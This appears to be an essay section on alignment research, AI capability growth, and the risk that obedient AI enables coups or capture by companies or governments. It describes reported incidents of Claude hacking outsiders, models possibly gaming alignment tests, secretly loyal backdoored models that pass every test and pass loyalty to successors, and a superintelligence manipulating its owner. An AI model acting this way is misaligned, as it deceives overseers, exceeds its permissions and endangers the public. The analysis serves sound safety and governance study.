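Researchers who expected alignment to be hard were right. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour would very likely have been noticed.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed that argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was probably low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its methods would have detected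 a higher risk. Their conclusion is therefore compatible with the models being misaligned but too weak to cause a catastrophe.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and METR kept its conclusions.

Reassurance based on the weakness of AI models may not last. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tracked the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. This was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks. The length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year. These are mostly software tasks, and completing them requires far less capability than overpowering people. But METR's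 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on much more private data, found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research. METR still judged the catastrophic risk from this automation to be low.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed some training to improve safety after a wave of misalignment incidents. She wrote that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training made the models better behaved or just better at the tests.

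None of this would have surprised the people who called alignment urgent in 2018, and they could reasonably have taken it as support for their choice of problem. It supports them much less if they also thought the principal's identity wouldn't matter until somebody had solved alignment.

### Useful to somebody long before it is safe

If a model finishes a 27-hour assignment half the time, then half the time it does what the person who set the assignment wanted. METR's capability figures are therefore also evidence about obedience. They don't show that a model would stay obedient if it could get away with disobeying, but its user can get a great deal of work out of it in the meantime.

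Some users want AI to help them do harm. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints an October 2026 post in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered a critic, the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin. Amodei wrote that tests of how much the company's models could help with biological weapons had given concerning results, and that the company had blocked potential attempts to misuse them this way. Such attempts would be pointless if the models did not follow users' instructions.

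These systems don't obey consistently. Calvin's list of complaints included incidents in which Anthropic's model Claude had hacked outsiders. Anthropic had told Congress that these were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals, and later backed away from that letter. An employer can't rely completely on such a system or on a person, but the employer who was defrauding pensioners managed with a human assistant.

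Grietzer (2024), in *The Problem With Alignment*, criticised the habit of dividing advanced AI agents into those that have learned human values and those motivated to take over or eliminate humanity. He traced this habit to Russell's centre at Berkeley in the late 2010s. On this view, teaching a machine human values is more or less enough for a good future and more or less necessary to avoid a takeover. Grietzer doubted both claims, because people are helpful and considerate to friends whose life plans they don't fully know, and a machine could understand human values without caring about them.

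He and his colleagues expected many systems to fall between the two kinds. These systems would be controllable enough to pursue a company's profit or a government's aims, and would amplify the harm those institutions already do. This describes the present fairly well. Yudkowsky argued that the builders' politics made no difference, but he assumed that badly aligned AI would be deadly as soon as it was powerful enough to matter, and so far it hasn't been.

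That was probably not foreseeable in 2004, because nobody had a system that could follow instructions on any topic. It was foreseeable by 2021, because Christiano expected years of useful work from systems that aimed only to do well in their next evaluation. But he didn't conclude that who owned those systems would matter throughout those years.

### Would obedient AI make agreement harder?

The assumption that the question could wait met a direct challenge in 2022. *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction*, a forum post, argued that solving intent alignment first might leave humanity in more danger than before. ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, and "x-risk" is existential risk.) The argument has four steps:

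1. Many people will have AI systems that do what they want, and those people want conflicting things.
2. The systems will act on these conflicts faster than courts, elections or negotiations can settle them.
3. No AI can act as the judge, because people won't accept a ruling from a machine they had no part in choosing.
4. The people who already have obedient AI will gain power, their advantages will compound, and they will have a reason to obstruct any method that would make AI answer to everyone.

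The fourth step bears most directly on whether the question could wait. Suppose ten companies have an equal chance of building the first very powerful, obedient AI, and the winner gets all the influence. Before anyone wins, each company can expect a tenth of the influence on average. An agreement to share equally would guarantee each company that tenth, so a company that dislikes gambling should sign. After one company wins, it would have to give up nine tenths of its influence under the same agreement.

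These invented figures make the argument look slightly stronger than it is. If the companies had to share with eight billion other people, each would give up nearly all of its expected tenth even before the race was over. Rivals can bargain early with each other much more easily than with the public, which would have to depend on legislation.

The post recommended working first on what it called societal alignment. Democratic processes would supply an AI with a regularly updated set of shared values, and people would make the decisions and resolve the conflicts. The AI might learn those values partly from legislation, regulations and court opinions. The post treated CEV as an undemocratic version of the same goal.

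One commenter replied that the post had missed why people concentrate on intent alignment. Some researchers believe that with current training methods, a sufficiently powerful AI couldn't faithfully pursue any goal without turning to power-seeking or to tricks that earn reward. The post's defence was that this problem applies just as much to societal alignment. That is true, but it strengthens the case for working on intent alignment, because neither project can succeed until somebody builds a machine that reliably pursues the goal people give it. It may be possible to work on this problem without handing obedient machines to whoever can pay, but that would require a plan for keeping the technique from spreading, which the post didn't offer.

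Another commenter suggested that sufficiently strong intent alignment already accounts for society's interests. A person who asks an AI to clone a strawberry also wants to stay healthy and doesn't want the AI to disrupt traffic, so an AI that understood the request would leave other people alone. The reply was that many people intend to disrupt the social order or hurt others. The commenter is right about ordinary requests, and Christiano's assistant would presumably know not to block the road on the way to buy apples, but the employer who defrauds pensioners has no unspoken wish to protect them.

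Others considered who would have AI. Power might stay spread out if nearly everybody had it, while a single thoughtful, altruistic team could use it to help think through the philosophical questions and then act on the answers. The post instead predicted that several people or organisations with conflicting aims would have obedient AI and most of humanity wouldn't. The commenter who imagined the altruistic team thought the post's worries would matter most if a full solution became easy for corporations and bad actors to use, and if AI progressed slowly enough for them to build powerful systems of their own. That might be a reason to keep such a solution secret, though the people keeping it secret could still misuse it.

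Koen Holtman, who in 2020 had wanted governments to regulate AI companies the way they regulate makers of medical equipment, agreed that researchers massively overlooked this kind of work. He thought the work was less interesting technically, and that many technical people would rather not even think about mediating between groups who might get angry with them. He expected progress to come mainly from laws banning certain uses of AI.

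The post appeared just after the period under study, but its argument doesn't depend on evidence from 2022. Kosoy had described a minority ruling through AI two years earlier, and the incentive to hold on to power was well known long before the 2020s. Grietzer added another reason why waiting isn't neutral, which is that early AI changes the economic and ideological conditions in which people develop later AI. If a society chooses a principal in 2030, the AI systems of the 2020s and the people they served will already have changed that society. Researchers could have worked out in 2018 that delay had this drawback, but they couldn't easily have known how soon they would face it.

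### How a coup could do without accomplices

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, gave the most detailed account so far of how somebody could use obedient AI to seize a country. They argue that sufficiently advanced AI could remove a plotter's need for willing soldiers and officials, even in an established democracy and even for one person acting alone. They describe three ways this could happen.

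A head of state or military commander could replace human staff with AI systems that are loyal to him personally, as Dafoe had warned in 2018. The danger comes from building these systems to obey one person whatever he asks, since an army of machines could instead follow the law or take orders from several independent authorities.

The loyalty could also be secret. The head of an AI company, or a few people with access to training, might build a model that behaves normally in every test but works for them when it matters. If AI systems help train their successors, the hidden loyalty could pass from one generation to the next until it reaches models that run weapons. A general who bought those models would then command forces that were secretly loyal to someone else.

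In the third way, a small group inside a company or government might have sole access to AI that is far better than any human at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers. The group could use this AI to build up its position until it was strong enough to take over, without needing an army or a hidden loyalty.

Davidson and colleagues ask developers to do several things about this:

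- Write and enforce rules that forbid their AI systems from helping with a coup, including rules that bind the company's own leaders.
- Audit models for secret loyalties.
- Give several independent groups access to the most capable systems, so that no small circle has them to itself.

They also want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, supervise the leading projects, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. If three companies supply the army's AI, a hidden loyalty in one company's systems is less likely to be decisive.

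The main weakness of these requests is that most are addressed to the people who would have to be restrained. A chief executive planning a coup won't commission an honest audit, but he may have to accept one that the company set up years earlier.

Auditing a model for secret loyalties is a technical problem much like ordinary alignment research. Both require finding out whether a model has an aim that its tests don't reveal, and the search is much the same whether the aim arose by accident or somebody put it there. Technical researchers who doubted in 2020 that they could do anything about minority rule had skills that would have been directly useful.

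Anthropic's August report gives some idea of how much attention the subject gets at a leading company. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a blog post about the report, lists its three threat models, which aren't meant to be exhaustive: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. The report's misalignment section also argues that the risk from "deliberately engineered misalignment" is low, which presumably covers secret loyalties. Judging by the table of contents, this argument takes up a page at most, while the case against severe accidental misalignment going unnoticed takes about twelve. Page counts are a crude measure, and accidental misalignment may well be more likely than deliberate misalignment, but the proportions resemble those of research before 2022.

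A company's leaders may already need the cooperation of fewer people. One item on Calvin's list was that Claude now leads 26 percent of AI development tasks at Anthropic. Amodei called that item and three others ordinary business. It probably is, but when a model leads a task, a human employee is less likely to notice something wrong and refuse to continue.

### Companies had to name a principal

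In a research paper, H can stand for anyone. But a company that sells the same chatbot to banks, schools and private individuals has to decide how it should respond when a bank's instructions conflict with those of its customer, as they eventually will. The assumption that developers could leave the principal unspecified therefore failed as soon as alignment techniques went into products.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a published description of how its models should behave, handles such conflicts with a chain of command. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI's rules come first, then the instructions of developers who build products on the model, then those of users. Below them are defaults that any of these parties can change. As OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains, a model should refuse a user who asks for help making a bomb, because helping would break a hard rule. If a user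 asks the model to mock him, it should generally comply, because the request outranks the default against abusive language.

OpenAI gives three aims for the document: to empower developers and users, to prevent serious harm, and to protect its own licence to operate from legal and reputational harm. So the company is itself one of the principals, and its interests sometimes have to be weighed against everyone else's.

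The first edition of OpenAI's Model Spec had rules that stood outside the chain of command. The second put them inside it, and Mowshowitz pointed out in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that this let whoever occupied the top level change the rest. The October 2025 version again has rules that no message to the model can override, but OpenAI writes those rules and can publish new ones.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models gives a similar order, with Anthropic first, then operators (the businesses that build on Claude), then users. It describes this as the usual order of trust, not a strict ranking. Users keep some protections that operators can't remove, and Claude may refuse even Anthropic's requests if they are seriously unethical.

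The two documents differ more in how they deal with seizures of power. OpenAI's makes commitments about how the company will let people use its models, and rules out persecution, mass surveillance and the erosion of participation in civic life. Anthropic's constitution gives Claude an absolute rule against helping anyone, including Anthropic, seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the armed forces or the economy. The constitution gives the same reason as *AI-Enabled Coups*. Claude may displace people who could have refused to help, so its refusal is meant to replace theirs. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether someone gained it through a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly.

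This is close to the machine that neither Dafoe nor Leike and colleagues had asked for. But the absolute rule protects the public much better from Anthropic's customers than from Anthropic itself, partly because of the problem of correction. In the same constitution, Anthropic asks Claude not to deceive its overseers, sabotage their work or resist retraining, since its values may have come out wrong. Claude can therefore refuse to join a coup, but it isn't supposed to stop someone who controls its training from producing a version that would join. The constitution also covers only Anthropic's general-access models, and the company makes some specialised models that don't fully fit it.

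Nobody elected either company to write these rankings. A government can claim a better right to speak for the public, but it is also the most likely buyer of an obedient army. Anthropic has already clashed with the US Department of War over limits on the military's use of its models, and Amodei counted that clash among the decisions that had hurt the company commercially. Anthropic's ability to refuse will reassure people who fear governments and trouble people who fear companies, since it gave a private business a say in national defence. Alignment research has no method for deciding between these views, and by 2026 executives, officials and their lawyers were handling the matter.

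Researchers in 2018 can't fairly be blamed for not writing a policy for products that didn't exist. The people closest to the products, including Askell and the InstructGPT researchers, saw early that someone would have to decide whom H stood for, and their employers gave their own intentions the highest priority.

### The case for still putting misalignment first

Many people who work on AI risk still think a misaligned superintelligence is a much more likely disaster than a human dictator with an obedient one. Their arguments have become more careful since Yudkowsky's remarks about al-Qaeda.

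Suppose a billionaire owns a superintelligence and tells it to make Mars habitable. If it does exactly what he said, it may use up the Earth for materials, killing him and everyone else. He would rather it did what he meant, but then it has to guess how he would trade speed against safety, the law and the survival of places he likes, including in situations he has never imagined. His wishes contradict one another, and they change with his mood and with how the machine words its questions. If the machine is willing to influence him, it could change him into someone easier to satisfy.

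To serve its owner well, the machine would have to care about the person he would want to become and protect that person from its own influence. This is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applied to one person. Those who put misalignment first think a machine that narrowly missed this goal would probably still kill everyone, including its owner. They expect far more attempts to end that way than in a stable dictatorship. They admit that if somebody solved alignment completely, the choice of whom the machine serves would become a real danger, and most would want it to serve all of humanity. Some add that even one ordinary person's considered wishes might produce a tolerable world, since most people care about somebody who cares about somebody else.

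The argument is strongest for a machine that reshapes the world on its own from a single order, and much weaker for a ruler who gives many small orders a day and checks the results. His machines need only recognise a protest, read private messages and guard a building, which they can do without understanding his deepest wishes. Critics reply that the tools of a lasting dictatorship, such as mass surveillance, autonomous weapons and automated policing, require weaker AI than human extinction does. If they are right, the danger from obedient AI could come first, and the dictator would already control the state when it started building more powerful AI.

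Events in 2026 have nevertheless given the defenders some support. Cotra reported that some researchers and industry leaders, including Amodei, now considered the risk of losing control of AI urgent enough to justify slowing its development. They had access to the systems and were responding to actual incidents. But their judgment that loss of control is an urgent danger doesn't show that capture is less likely. Without a settled way to measure the risk of losing control, nobody can say with much confidence how the risks of misalignment and capture now compare.

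The two dangers may also be harder to separate than that comparison assumes. A commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* observed that if an AI took over a country on someone's orders and then handed him the power, this would be a sign that alignment was working. But the commenter also argued that such an attempt would make it very easy for misaligned systems to take power for themselves. The plotter has to trust his AI with the means of seizing a country, and he can't easily have people monitor it for misalignment, because they might expose him. On this view, someone who worries only about misalignment still has good reason to want rules against AI-enabled coups.
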